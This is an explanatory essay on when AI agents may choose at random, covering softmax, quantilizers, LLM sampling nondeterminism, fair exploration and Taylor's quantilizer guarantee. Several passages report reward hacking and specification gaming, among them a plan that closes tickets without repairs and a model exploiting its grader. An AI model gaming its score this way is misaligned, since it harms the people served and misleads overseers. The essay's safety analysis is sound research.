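# The Ethics of Random Choice by AI Agents

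## What does it mean for an AI agent to choose at random?

An AI agent is a computer program that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as booking a contractor or changing a file, often without a person approving each step. The standard textbook agent scores every option and takes the highest-scoring one. Some agents instead pick an option by chance, and the scores affect only the odds.

Whether people may let an agent choose at random when its actions affect others is both a moral and an engineering question. Defenders of random choice argue that it limits the damage when the score is wrong. Some also see it as a way to deal with moral disagreement, or to be fair to people who need the same thing. Critics reply that a random draw will sometimes pick a worse option, and that a person it harms can reasonably ask for a better explanation than bad luck. They add that chance makes an agent harder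 to predict and makes it less clear who is responsible for what the agent did.

### Policies, scores and odds

A policy is the rule an agent follows to choose what to do in each situation. A deterministic policy specifies one action for each situation. An agent with such a policy can still send out a plumber in January and a painter in June, as long as it does the same thing whenever the same situation recurs. A stochastic policy specifies only the probability of each action, so the agent may act differently tomorrow than today even if nothing relevant has changed.

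Most agents rank their options by a proxy score, a number that imperfectly represents what people want. A housing authority, for example, might score repair plans by how many complaints each would close, so a morning spent fixing squeaky doors could outrank a morning spent restoring one family's heating. An agent that always takes the top-scoring option is a maximizer, and any flaw in the score affects its choices.

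Suppose a housing authority uses an agent to choose among four plans for its one repair crew. Plan A has a proxy score of 10, plan B 9, plan C 8 and plan D 2. The authority's records show that its human dispatchers, in this situation, choose A 1% of the time, B 9%, C 40% and D 50%. These percentages are a base distribution, which gives the probability that a trusted source would take each action. The records do not show why the dispatchers so rarely choose A. They may have overlooked a good plan, or they may know something about it that the score leaves out.

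A maximizer takes A every time. A softmax policy also favors A, but it spreads some of the odds over the other plans by this formula:

P(a) = e^(s(a)/T) ÷ [ e^(s(A)/T) + e^(s(B)/T) + e^(s(C)/T) + e^(s(D)/T) ]

Here P(a) is the probability of plan a, s(a) is its proxy score, e is the constant 2.718..., and T is a setting called temperature. A plan's odds rise exponentially with its score. At temperature 1, each extra point multiplies the odds by about 2.7, and the four plans get weights of about 22,026, 8,103, 2,981 and 7. Dividing each weight by their sum gives probabilities of about 66.5% for A, 24.5% for B, 9% for C and 0.02% for D.

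Temperature controls how evenly the policy spreads probability across the plans. At temperature 2, A's probability falls to about 50% and D's rises to almost 1%. At temperature 0.5, A's is about 87%. As the temperature approaches zero, the policy turns into a maximizer, and at very high temperatures each plan's probability approaches a quarter. At any temperature above zero, even the worst plan has some chance of being chosen.

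The softmax policy in this form does not use the dispatchers' preferences. It selects their favorite, D, about once in 4,500 times and their least favorite, A, two times in three. It is also sensitive to the size of the scores. If a data error raised A's score from 10 to 20, the policy would select A more than 99.99% of the time.

A quantilizer uses the base distribution as well as the score. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed it in a paper for a 2016 workshop. MIRI's announcement, *New paper*, describes the rule as picking a random action from the top n% of some distribution, sorted by expected utility (here, by proxy score). The distribution might weight each action by how likely a human is to take it. The fraction kept is usually written q.

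100 typical choices by the dispatchers, sorted by score, consist of one A, nine Bs, forty Cs and fifty Ds. With q = 0.2, the agent keeps the top twenty, which are the one A, all nine Bs and ten of the Cs, and picks one of them at random. It therefore picks A 5% of the time, B 45%, C 50%, and never D.

| Plan | Proxy score | Human dispatchers | Maximizer | Softmax, T = 1 | Quantilizer, q = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
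| A | 10 | 1% | 100% | 66.5% | 5% |
| B | 9 | 9% | 0 | 24.5% | 45% |
| C | 8 | 40% | 0 | 9% | 50% |
| D | 2 | 50% | 0 | 0.02% | 0 |
| Average proxy score | | 5.11 | 10 | 9.57 | 8.55 |

When q = 1, the quantilizer reproduces the dispatchers' odds. When q is 0.01 or less, it always chooses A, because A alone makes up the top 1% of their choices. For values in between, no plan can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was among the dispatchers, and the quantilizer's safety guarantee depends on this cap. Only the order of the scores matters, so an error that raised A's score from 10 to 20 would not change the quantilizer's odds.

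On the proxy score, both random policies average lower than the maximizer, by about 0.4 points for softmax and 1.45 for the quantilizer. Whether tenants lose anything depends on how well the score tracks what they need.

*Quantilization*, an entry on LessWrong, a discussion site where much early work on AI safety appeared, describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. Language models, by contrast, use softmax constantly, though to choose words rather than plans.

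### Where the chance comes from

To make a draw, a program generates a number between 0 and 1 and picks the option assigned to the range that number falls in. For the quantilizer above, a number below 0.05 could mean A, a number from 0.05 up to 0.50 could mean B, and anything higher could mean C. The number normally comes from a pseudo-random sequence, which looks patternless even though the computer calculates it. The calculation starts from a number called the seed, and using the same seed again produces the same draws.

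The "5%" could be an epistemic probability, which is how likely an outcome is on someone's evidence, or an objective chance, which is how likely it is on the best evidence anyone could have. A tenant who knows the quantilizer's odds, but not the seed, should put the probability of plan A at 5%. An engineer with the seed and the code can work out that the next number is 0.31 and that the crew will therefore follow plan B. The objective chance of plan B was therefore 100% before the program ran. A device that takes its numbers from radioactive decay comes closer to giving plan A a 5% objective chance.

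Language-model agents add a less tidy kind of chance. A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the agent's actions follow from that text. For example, a command to a booking system is a string of tokens. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines, September 2025) describes the step at which chance enters. Software turns the model's output into a probability distribution over possible next tokens, picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the step.

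A small difference in how an agent describes a problem can change what it does later. Suppose the housing agent, when handling a request, has a 70% chance of describing a leak as "urgent" and a 30% chance of describing it as "routine". It follows plan A 90% of the time after "urgent", but only 20% of the time after "routine". The overall probability of plan A is then 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 69%. The same request can therefore lead to different actions, with probabilities that no designer chose.

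Temperature works here as it does in the formula above, with tokens in place of plans. NYU's *Effect of Temperature*, a guide for university staff and students, gives the example of a model finishing a sentence about the sky on a sunny day. At temperature 2, a high setting, the model might answer "blue" or "a really peculiar shade of chartreuse today". In documentation from early 2025, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, described temperature as the "amount of randomness injected into the response" and set it to 1.0 by default.

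A policy is often not deterministic even at temperature 0, when the software always takes the most probable token. Thinking Machines traces the variation mainly to how busy the server is. Computers round numbers, so the order of an addition can change its result. For example, a program can get 0 for (0.1 + 10^20) - 10^20 but 0.1 for 0.1 + (10^20 - 10^20). A server handles many people's requests in one batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which it adds up the numbers for each request. When two tokens are almost equally probable, the small difference that results can change which one the software takes. So the housing agent's choice of plan could depend on how many other people were using the same server at the time. Thinking Machines also describes how to rewrite the calculations so that batch size no longer matters.

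During 2026, the largest AI companies stopped letting developers set the temperature on many of their newer models. Anthropic's migration guide says that any non-default temperature produces an error on Claude Opus 4.7 and later Opus models, and that a temperature of 0 never guaranteed identical outputs. Its *Claude Platform release notes* say that the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October 2026, can also reject the setting. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* strongly recommended leaving temperature at 1.0 because lower values might cause looping or weaker reasoning. Google then began ignoring the setting from Gemini 3.6 Flash on, and it plans to return an error in future generations. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* instructs developers to remove temperature whenever the model's reasoning is on, and they cannot switch reasoning off in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol.

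The models still sample, so a housing authority building on them gets a stochastic policy whether it wants one or not, and has fewer ways to adjust it. Fixing the seed offers limited help. OpenAI's *Advanced usage* calls Chat Completions outputs "non-deterministic by default" and promises only "(mostly) deterministic" results to developers who fix the seed and every other setting. LangChain, which makes software for building agents, similarly describes a fixed seed for Google's models as a best effort without a guarantee.

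In the sense that matters for ethics, a lottery is a decision in which known odds settle who gets what or which action an agent takes. It is weighted if the odds are unequal. The quantilizer runs a weighted lottery over plans, with odds of 5, 45 and 50 that anyone can write down beforehand. A language-model agent that samples a plan on its own does not run a lottery, because nobody knows its odds over plans. Developers could once get some idea of those odds from the probabilities of individual tokens, but OpenAI tells them in its guide to drop requests for those figures as well when reasoning is on. They can still estimate the odds by repeating a request a thousand times and counting the results. If the authority wants a proper lottery, it is safer to write down the odds and have the agent call a separate program that makes the draw.

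### What a draw can settle

Three different things can hang on a draw, and the repair crew can illustrate each of them.

Suppose A to D are four ways of repairing the same boiler in the same building. The draw determines which action the agent takes, but the same tenants wait for heat under every plan. The usual reason for drawing is doubt about the score, since the top plan may look best only because the score leaves something out.

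If each plan instead sends the crew to a different household, the draw settles who benefits. When two households need the crew equally, a lottery may be the fair way to choose between them, even if the agent has perfect information. This reason doesn't apply to the boiler, because choosing one repair method over another isn't unfair to the method rejected.

Finally, the authority's staff might disagree about what matters. Some would send the crew where it helps the most people, and others would send it to the worst-off household first. They may disagree even if they know exactly what each plan would do and for whom. A draw could settle which moral view to follow this time, perhaps with odds that reflect how many staff hold each view or how confident they are in it.

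One draw can settle all three at once, so the reasons for them are easy to confuse. In practice, though, one kind of randomness can occur without another. If the option "draw lots between the two households" has the highest score, a maximizer takes that option every time, and the only chance involved is in the lots. Conversely, a quantilizer could randomly draw a plan that always sends the crew to the same street, in which case chance plays no part in how the plan treats tenants.

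When people have a stake in a draw, we can judge it ex ante, by their prospects beforehand, or ex post, by what happens to them afterward. The two judgments can differ. Two households that each have a 50% chance of getting the crew are equal ex ante but unequal ex post, when only one has heat.

### Ties, near-ties and acceptable options

How much a random choice gives up depends on which options are in the draw. If plans A and B both scored exactly 10, they would be in an exact tie. The maximizer's rule would then run out, and the agent would need some way to break the tie. A coin would cost nothing by the proxy score, but neither would alphabetical order, so the tie alone permits a draw without giving a reason to prefer one. (Softmax gives tied plans equal odds. A quantilizer divides their share by how often the dispatchers choose each.)

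The actual scores of A and B, 10 and 9, may be a near-tie, depending on how accurate the scoring is. A one-point gap is weak evidence that A is better if scores for the same plan commonly vary by two points between assessments, but it puts A clearly ahead on that measure if they vary by only a hundredth of a point. Tossing a coin instead of choosing A lowers the expected score by half a point. In a near-tie, nobody can be confident that any tenant would be worse off as a result, but half a point is still the best estimate of the loss unless there is reason to think the score is biased.

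Acceptable options can differ much more in quality. An action is acceptable if it meets the agent's standard for being permitted, whether or not it is the best. If the authority permits any plan that scores 8 or more, then A, B and C are all acceptable, and an even draw among them averages 9. Everyone involved might still agree that C is worse than A. Including C in the draw then requires a reason strong enough to outweigh the foreseeable loss, because C's being acceptable means only that the agent broke no rule by choosing it.

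This last distinction is less clear for quantilizers. MIRI presents quantilization as a formal version of satisficing, which means settling for an option that meets some minimum level. But q specifies a share of the dispatchers' choices, not a fixed minimum score. If the dispatchers chose A 1% of the time, B and C 2% each and D the other 95%, a quantilizer with q = 0.2 would choose D, which has a score of 2, three times in four. The authority therefore has to remove any unacceptable plan before the draw.

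## Why choose at random when one option looks best?

Putting plan C in a draw with plan A means the crew may carry out the lower-scoring plan. Decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose, has a short argument that an agent never gains from such a draw.

### The averaging argument

The expected value of a draw is the average of its options' values, weighted by their odds. If we take the repair crew's scores at face value for now, it is:

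V = 10 × P(A) + 9 × P(B) + 8 × P(C) + 2 × P(D)

V is an average, so it cannot exceed the largest value being averaged, which is 10. The quantilizer's V is 8.55. Moving ten percentage points of probability from C to A would raise it by 0.2, and shifting more probability to A would keep raising it until A is certain to be chosen.

In *Why Be Random?* (2019), the philosopher Thomas Icard lists the assumptions behind this argument. The agent must be able to assign a probability to every relevant fact, such as whether a boiler part is in stock. Those facts must not depend on what the agent chooses or whether it tosses a coin to decide. The method of choosing must have no advantages or disadvantages of its own, and the agent must be able to carry out whichever fixed policy is best. When random choice seems sensible, one of these assumptions is usually false.

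Icard thinks two reasons for randomizing are sound. One is that an agent may have to act before it can think further, and the best option it has found so far may involve choosing at random. A soccer player taking a penalty kick has no time to work out which way the goalkeeper will dive, but kicking left or right at random gives at least an even chance of avoiding the dive. Icard calls this reason banal, and it gives the housing agent little reason to randomize, because that agent already has four scores and can sort them instantly. It matters more when an agent has no probabilities or scores it can trust.

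### What a coin does for a poor memory

Icard's other reason holds even for an agent with unlimited time to think, as long as its memory is limited. Suppose an agent watches repeated flips of a coin that lands heads either 99% or 90% of the time, with each kind equally likely. After every flip, the agent guesses which kind it is, and it can remember only its current guess.

The best fixed rule is to begin with "99%" and switch permanently to "90%" at the first tails. The agent is correct about 68% of the time after 100 flips, but only 57% after 200, and it is barely better than chance after 500. Its accuracy falls because even the 99% coin eventually lands tails, and the agent can't switch back.

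A little randomness fixes this. When the agent is guessing "90%" and sees heads, it switches back to "99%" with a probability of about 3%. If the coin is the 99% kind, tails come up about once in 100 flips and the agent then takes about 30 flips to return to "99%", so its guess is right about 77% of the time. If the coin is the 90% kind, tails come up about once in ten flips and quickly return the agent to "90%", so its guess is again right about 77% of the time. Martin Hellman and Thomas Cover proved the general result behind this example around 1970.

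The averaging argument fails here because it relies on treating a random policy as an average of fixed policies that the agent could have followed instead. No fixed policy that fits in this agent's memory, and no average of such policies, does better than chance in the long run.

A housing agent that starts each request with no record of earlier ones has a similar problem. If the right policy is to send an inspector to one job in ten, the agent can't keep count, but it can give each job a 10% chance of an inspection. The authority could instead give the agent a logbook. Icard accepts that more memory can remove the need for chance, so the agent's lack of memory is a reason to randomize only when extra memory is unavailable or would take too many resources.

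Kevin Zollman (2020), in *On the normative status of mixed strategies*, finds perhaps the strongest case for randomizing in a similar example. A driver should turn at the second of two identical barns but can't remember whether she has already passed one. Turning at the second barn is worth 3, turning at the first is worth 0, and never turning is worth 1. If she always turns at a barn, she gets 0 because she turns at the first. Turning with probability 1/4 at each barn has an expected value of 9/8, which is better than never turning, because she has some chance of passing the first barn and turning at the second.

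Zollman worries that she won't stick to this plan. When she sees a barn, she should think there is a 3/7 chance that it is the second one, so turning for certain is worth 9/7. He takes this to be better than keeping to her plan, but on the same odds the plan is also worth 9/7, so this comparison gives her no reason to abandon it.

### Zollman's doubts

Zollman has a broader doubt about people who prefer a draw to the options in it, and asks, "Why 'mix' a worse option with a better one?" Suppose the authority prefers an even draw between A and C to choosing C, and the draw gives C. By its own ranking, the authority is now worse off than before the result. It would rather not have looked, and it would like to draw again. If the second draw also gives C, the authority has the same reason to want a third.

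Some decision theories allow an agent to prefer a random choice between two options to either option itself. Zollman describes a traveler who knows only that the chance of a flight delay is between 20% and 70%. If she judges each itinerary by its lowest expected value across that range, tossing a coin between two itineraries can look better than booking either. Once she learns that the coin chose the short layover, she may wish she had booked the long one. An agent that draws and acts in a single step leaves no time to reconsider, but the staff may still have to defend a plan they would replace if they could.

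Jianfei Shao (2025), in *Random Decisions as Rational Decisions*, argues that the method of choosing can have value of its own. He imagines a diner who is 51% confident that restaurant A is better than restaurant B. A good meal is worth 10 and a poor one 5, so A has an expected value of 7.55, B 7.45 and a coin toss 7.5. People tend to blame themselves when their own choice turns out badly but blame luck when a coin's does, so the toss may spare the diner some regret. If avoiding that regret is worth more than the 0.05 she gives up, she should toss the coin. The argument applies poorly to the repair crew, though it may be good advice about dinner, because the staff would be spared the regret while the tenants lived with the worse plan.

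### Opponents, copies and experiments

Random choice has a clearer use against people who try to predict the agent. Suppose the authority can inspect one of two contractors each week, and each contractor cuts corners whenever it expects no inspection. If the authority follows a fixed rule that the contractors know, one of them knows each week that it won't be inspected. An even draw gives each a 50% chance of inspection every week. The averaging argument doesn't apply, because the contractors' behavior depends on how the authority chooses.

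Zollman replies that the benefit comes from being unpredictable to others, which an agent can achieve without a random draw. In a simplified form of poker that Richard Bellman and David Blackwell analyzed in 1949, a player can let the value of her hidden card decide when to bluff, so that she always knows what she will do but her opponent doesn't. A secret inspection schedule would work the same way. The schedule would be harder to keep secret if contractors could run the same software on the same data, whereas even someone who knew the whole policy couldn't predict an inspection chosen by a random draw.

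Choosing at random can also help when nobody is hostile. If ten copies of a deterministic agent each look for the least busy contractor, they may all call the same one. The argument against randomizing holds the other agents' choices fixed, but the copies share a policy, so changing it changes what all ten do. Zollman discusses a human version in which a bar is pleasant only if some people stay home. A rule that everyone should go with a certain probability is easy to announce and treats everyone alike. For the ten software agents, a coordinator that assigned contractors would work better still, because independent random choices would leave some agents calling the same contractor.

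Experiments are a more doubtful case. Suppose the authority wants to test a new repair method in two of four buildings, and two of the four have old boilers. There are six ways to pick the pair, and two of them put both old boilers in the same group. A simple draw would therefore spoil the test a third of the time, so the authority should deliberately put one old boiler in each group. Defenders of randomized trials answer that nobody can list every difference that might matter, which amounts to denying that the experimenter has a complete set of probabilities. Zollman adds that a draw can persuade skeptics who suspect the experimenter of choosing the easiest cases. The audience's reaction then depends on the method, so the assumption of independence fails too.

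### Trying things out on people

Exploration means taking an action with uncertain results to learn from it. Suppose a hundred similar repairs are coming up, and plan A is known to be worth 10. Plan C's score of 8 averages two possibilities, a one-in-three chance that it is really worth 12 and a two-in-three chance that it is worth 6, and one trial would show which is true.

Trying C on the first job loses 2 points on average, but it has a one-in-three chance of gaining 2 points on each of the other 99 jobs, for an average gain of 66 points. The agent should therefore try C first, even though A looks better for that job. If A still looks better on the last job, the agent should choose A, because there are no later jobs where it could use what it learns about C.

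None of this requires chance, since the agent can schedule C first. As Icard points out, someone who could foresee every possible sequence of trials and results would choose the sequence with the highest expected payoff. In realistic problems that calculation is far too large, so the assumption that the agent can work out its best fixed policy fails. Random exploration is a substitute that takes far less computation. It justifies choosing at random only if someone records the results and uses them.

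Meta runs a system of this kind on real users. *Predictive Response Optimization* (Wilson, Goh and colleagues, 2025) describes how Instagram and Facebook respond to accounts suspected of scraping, the automated copying of users' data. The responses include showing a puzzle, demanding a code sent by text message and disabling the account. The system has a range of predictions for how well each response will work. It draws one prediction at random from each range and chooses the response with the best draw, so it sometimes picks a response whose effects are uncertain.

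Engineers added a new response on Facebook that logged an account out and then limited it to one device. For about a month afterward, the system made worse choices, and automated requests rose while users' engagement fell. But over the last five days of the experiment, automated requests were 3.0% lower than in a comparison group, with no significant change in the time people spent on the site.

Wilson and colleagues defend the practice by arguing that it reduces harm overall, although "not all local decisions can be perfect". They included only accounts that their classifiers flagged with more than 90% precision, but an error rate just under 10% would still mean roughly 100,000 innocent users among the 1.06 million accounts in the test group. They call the selection of subjects equitable because a random number decided who took part, and they treat acceptance of the terms of service as a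 sufficient substitute for individual consent.

Random selection can make entry to an experiment fair without distributing the harms fairly. Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that the system can be too harsh on "power users", legitimate users whose activity looks automated. They also acknowledge that this group is too small to affect the overall measures. Optimizing those measures is therefore unlikely to correct the mistake.

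Baek and Farias (2021), in *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining*, show how such burdens can fall on one group. To adapt their simplest example, suppose two buildings could both use a new valve. The usual repair is worth 9 in the first building and 10 in the second, and the valve will turn out to be worth 8 in either. Each test loses 1 point in the first building and 2 in the second, so running every test in the first building keeps the total loss lowest. Its tenants then bear the whole loss, and the second building's tenants learn the result without losing anything. Baek and Farias prove that, under broad conditions, policies that minimize the total loss are unfair in this way.

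Their alternative measures how much each group gains from pooled learning over what it would have achieved alone, and maximizes the sum of the logarithms of those gains. A logarithm falls without limit as a gain approaches zero, so the rule never leaves a group with no gain. They tested it on data about doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, with patients grouped by race and age. It spread the benefits more evenly but slightly increased the total loss.

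Sharing the burden doesn't settle whether the authority may impose it. In *On Consequentialism and Fairness*, Card and Smith (2020) ask who gets to weigh present harms against future benefits. They note that a bank could learn more about borrowers by granting some loans at random, but a loan that someone can't afford may seriously harm them. They regard medical trials as a special case because people broadly agree on the goal, the findings are likely to apply to other patients, and established rules protect the participants. Social policy often lacks all three. In *Exploring or Exploiting?*, Bird, Barocas and colleagues consider the ethical questions about self-directed experiments urgent because the systems involved affect services such as transportation.

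Tenants in a trial of plan C are owed more than Facebook's users received. Meta couldn't know in advance whom its classifiers would flag, and people who knew about the study might have behaved differently. A housing authority has neither excuse, because it can tell tenants about the trial and let them decline. It should try only plans that would be acceptable even if they went badly, and send the crew back at its own expense if C turns out to be worth 6. The tenants who took the risk should be among those who benefit from what the authority learns.

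### Is a worse outcome ever permitted for no reason?

The averaging argument is about rationality, and an agent can be irrational without wronging anyone. In 2006, the philosopher Ben Bradley raised the corresponding moral objection to satisficing consequentialism, the view that an act is permissible if its outcome is good enough. He objected that this view lets a person prevent a better outcome and bring about a worse one for no reason, as long as the worse one is good enough.

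Suppose heat returns to every apartment on Tuesday under plan A, Wednesday under plan B and Thursday under plan C. The plans are otherwise identical, and the authority counts anything before Friday as good enough. A dispatcher who switched the crew from A to C on a whim would leave everyone cold for two extra days. That seems plainly wrong, though the authority's standard would permit it.

Choosing among the three plans by an even draw doesn't answer the objection. Each household waits one extra day on average, and two if the draw selects C. Compared with plan A, every tenant has worse prospects before the draw and a worse outcome if it selects B or C. The authority can't blame chance, because it knew C's odds when it set up the draw and could have chosen A at no extra cost.

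Some defenders of satisficing instead require an agent to do as well as it could at a certain level of effort, which excuses some worse outcomes that are easier to achieve. Slater, in *Satisficers Still Get Away with Murder!*, grants that Richard Yetter Chappell's version avoids the usual counterexamples, but argues that its verdicts should still concern us. Either way, this standard offers little help to the housing agent. Once the agent has scored all the plans, choosing A takes no more effort than drawing C, since the crew's work is the same under each.

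The objection is weaker if C is worse only on a score that the staff have reason to distrust. Plan A's score of 10 might not account for an unsafe shortcut that the dispatchers know about. If the draw then selects C, nobody can be confident that the tenants have lost anything.

Even so, an unreliable score alone doesn't justify a draw. Suppose the staff think there is a 30% chance that plan A has a hidden flaw that makes it worthless. Its expected value is then 0.7 × 10, or 7, and if they trust the other scores, the agent should take plan B every time. When the staff can quantify their doubt, they should adjust the score for it, and the averaging argument then applies to the corrected score. A draw becomes a serious option when they suspect an error but can't say where it is or how large it is, since dividing the odds among the plans may then limit the worst-case loss from a bad score.

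The authority should therefore check why C scores lower before it lets the agent draw. If C is worse for every tenant on facts that nobody disputes, and the authority would learn nothing by trying it, it should remove C from the list, even though C meets the minimum standard.

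## Does random choice limit the harm from a mistaken goal?

The housing authority's staff may suspect an error in the proxy score without being able to find it. Wherever the error is, a quantilizer is guaranteed to do, on average, at most a fixed multiple of the harm that its trusted source, here the human dispatchers, would do.

Even a small error in a maximizer's goal can matter a great deal, because the option with the highest score is often the one that the score overrates most. MIRI's announcement gives the example of an agent told to win money on the stock market, which might cause a crash because its goal doesn't account for crashes. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that sets two railroad switches. People value the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the setting worth 0 makes two trains collide.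 The agent values the first three settings correctly but values the collision at 1, so a maximizer chooses the collision. Cross and colleagues prove that if people consider no outcome perfect, a mistake about a single outcome can lead a sufficiently powerful optimizer to the worst outcome. They see this as a reason to build agents that optimize less, such as quantilizers.

### The guarantee and its proof

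Let D(a) be the probability of action a under the base distribution, and let H(a) be the total base probability of all the actions that score higher than a. If no two actions tie, a quantilizer that keeps the top fraction q chooses a with probability Q(a):

- Q(a) = D(a) ÷ q, if H(a) + D(a) ≤ q
- Q(a) = (q − H(a)) ÷ q, if H(a) < q < H(a) + D(a)
- Q(a) = 0, if H(a) ≥ q

The middle line applies to an action that straddles the cutoff. With q = 0.2, that action is the repair crew's plan C. Plans A and B score higher and have a total base probability of 0.1, so C gets (0.2 − 0.1) ÷ 0.2, or 50%. If several actions tie at the cutoff, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) divides the remaining probability among them in proportion to their base probabilities.

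On every line, Q(a) is at most D(a) ÷ q. The first line equals that amount, the second is smaller because q − H(a) is less than D(a), and the third is zero. So no action is more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution.

Now let c(a) be the hidden cost of action a, meaning any harm that the proxy score leaves out. It can be zero but not negative. Multiplying each action's probability by its hidden cost and adding up the results gives the expected hidden cost:

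Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ Σ (D(a) ÷ q) c(a) = (1/q) × Σ D(a) c(a)

The last sum is the expected hidden cost of the base distribution, so the quantilizer's expected hidden cost is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. This is Jessica Taylor's result. The proof doesn't require knowing what the hidden costs are or which actions have them.

Taylor also showed that no other policy with the same guarantee has a higher average proxy score. Suppose a policy P has an expected hidden cost of at most 1/q times the base's for every possible cost function. That includes the function that assigns 1 to a single action a and 0 to all the others. P's expected cost is then P(a) and the base's is D(a), so P(a) can't exceed D(a) ÷ q. Since a could be any action, every action has such a limit. To maximize the average score under these limits, a policy should give the highest-scoring action as much probability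 as its limit allows, then do the same for the next highest, until the total reaches 100%. For the crew, that means 5% for A, 45% for B and the remaining 50% for C, which are the probabilities the quantilizer assigns.

### A flaw in plan A

Suppose plan A scores 10 because it closes tickets without repairing anything. The score counts closed tickets, so it leaves out the harm to tenants, which we can set at 100 points. The other three plans cause no unscored harm.

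The dispatchers choose A 1% of the time, so their expected hidden harm is 1. The quantilizer chooses it 5% of the time, so its expected harm is 5, the most the theorem allows. The expected harm is 66.5 for plain softmax at temperature 1 and 100 for the maximizer.

The quantilizer does worse than the dispatchers overall, even though these figures make it look safe. Its average proxy score of 8.55 minus its hidden cost of 5 leaves 3.55, while the dispatchers' 5.11 minus 1 leaves 4.11. A less selective quantilizer, with q = 0.5, would beat both. It would choose A 2% of the time, B 18% and C 80%, so its average proxy score would be 8.22 and its hidden cost 2, which leaves 6.22.

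The right value of q depends on the hidden cost, which the authority doesn't know, but it can reason from a guess about its dispatchers. If their hidden cost averages at most k points, the quantilizer with q = 0.2 guarantees at least 8.55 − 5k, the one with q = 0.5 guarantees 8.22 − 2k, and copying the dispatchers guarantees 5.11 − k. The quantilizer with q = 0.2 has a better guarantee than the one with q = 0.5 only if k is below 0.11. Copying the dispatchers has a better guarantee than q = 0.5 once k is above 3.11. An authority with serious doubts about its score should keep q large.

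### What the draw adds

The theorem covers the worst possible cost function. For an agent that always takes action a, this is one where only a has a hidden cost. The agent then incurs that cost every time, while the dispatchers incur it with probability D(a), so the agent's expected cost is 1/D(a) times theirs. This ratio is 100 for plan A, about 11 for plan B, 2.5 for plan C and 2 for plan D.

Always choosing plan C therefore has a stronger guarantee than the quantilizer with q = 0.2, whose ratio is 5, and scores only 0.55 points lower on the proxy. A quantilizer with q = 0.4 has the same ratio as plan C and an average score of about 8.28, compared with 8 for plan C, so randomness adds only about 0.28 points in this example.

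Random choice limits harm much more when every single action is rare. Suppose the dispatchers choose equally often among 1,000 plans, one of which is bad. An agent that always chooses the same plan could be choosing the bad one, and its expected hidden cost would then be 1,000 times the dispatchers'. A quantilizer with q = 0.2 picks at random from the 200 best-scoring plans, so each has a 0.5% chance and the expected hidden cost is at most 5 times the dispatchers'. *Embedded Agency* (2019) makes a similar point about a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it. Choosing at random is very likely safe, but always taking the shiniest apple may not be, because the rotten one might have the most wax on it.

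Real agents are usually closer to the second case. An agent that writes an email or a series of commands has a huge number of possible outputs, and people would rarely produce any one of them word for word. The authority could reduce the number by grouping similar outputs, but it would have to know which differences between them were harmless.

None of this applies if the staff can estimate each plan's risk of a flaw, because they can correct the scores and skip the draw.

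### Softmax with a base distribution

Plain softmax does badly here because it ignores the dispatchers. A version that takes them into account multiplies each plan's softmax weight by its base probability:

P(a) = D(a) e^(s(a)/T) ÷ Σ D(b) e^(s(b)/T)

The sum in the denominator runs over every plan b. At temperature 1, the probabilities are about 10.3% for A, 34% for B, 55.6% for C and 0.2% for D, so the expected hidden cost is about 10.3.

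| Policy | Average proxy score | Expected hidden cost | Score minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human dispatchers | 5.11 | 1 | 4.11 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.5 | 8.22 | 2 | 6.22 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.2 | 8.55 | 5 | 3.55 |
| Softmax weighted by the base, T = 1 | 8.53 | 10.3 | −1.7 |
| Plain softmax, T = 1 | 9.57 | 66.5 | −56.9 |
| Maximizer | 10 | 100 | −90 |

The weighted softmax and the quantilizer with q = 0.2 have almost the same average score, but the softmax has twice the hidden cost. It also has no cap that holds for all scores. If a data error raised A's score from 10 to 20, even the weighted softmax would choose A more than 99.9% of the time.

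This kind of softmax matters because it is the theoretical optimum of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method developers use to train language models. In RLHF, a reward model learns to predict which responses people prefer, and its predictions serve as the proxy score. Developers then train the language model to get high scores, minus a penalty for moving away from its earlier behavior. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages the logarithm of how many times more likely each response has become. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) explains that the best policy for this objective is the base distribution with each response weighted exponentially by its score. The temperature in the formula above is the strength of the penalty. Actual training only approximates this policy.

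Developers use the KL penalty to limit reward hacking, in which a model gets high scores by exploiting mistakes in the scoring. In one experiment reported in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a model trained without a penalty exploited its grader 49.8% of the time under one type of prompt. A heavy penalty suppressed the exploits but also kept the model's accuracy within 3 points of its level before training. Some developers leave the penalty out altogether, according to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). People therefore can't assume that a language model already has the protection of a base distribution.

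### Theorems and games from 2019

Taylor's theorem assumes that everything the score leaves out is harmful. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, asked what happens if the score also leaves out benefits. He defined an action's true value as its proxy score plus a hidden part that can be positive or negative, and assumed that the hidden part averages at least −k in the human demonstrations.

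If hidden benefits can't exceed a limit c, the quantilizer's average true value is at least its average proxy score minus both k/q and c × (1 − q)/q. Carey shows that quantilizing gives the best available guarantee under this assumption. Setting c = 0 gives Taylor's result.

The last term is necessary because a quantilizer can discard actions whose hidden benefits offset the hidden costs of others. Suppose plan D, which the dispatchers choose half the time, prevents leaks that nobody records, for a hidden benefit of 2 points. That benefit averages 1 point, which cancels the average hidden cost of 1 point from plan A, so the dispatchers' net hidden cost is zero. Without the last term, the limit on the quantilizer's loss would be five times zero, which is zero. But the quantilizer never chooses D and chooses A 5% of the time, so it loses 5 points on average. Carey's full formula allows for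 a loss of up to 8 points.

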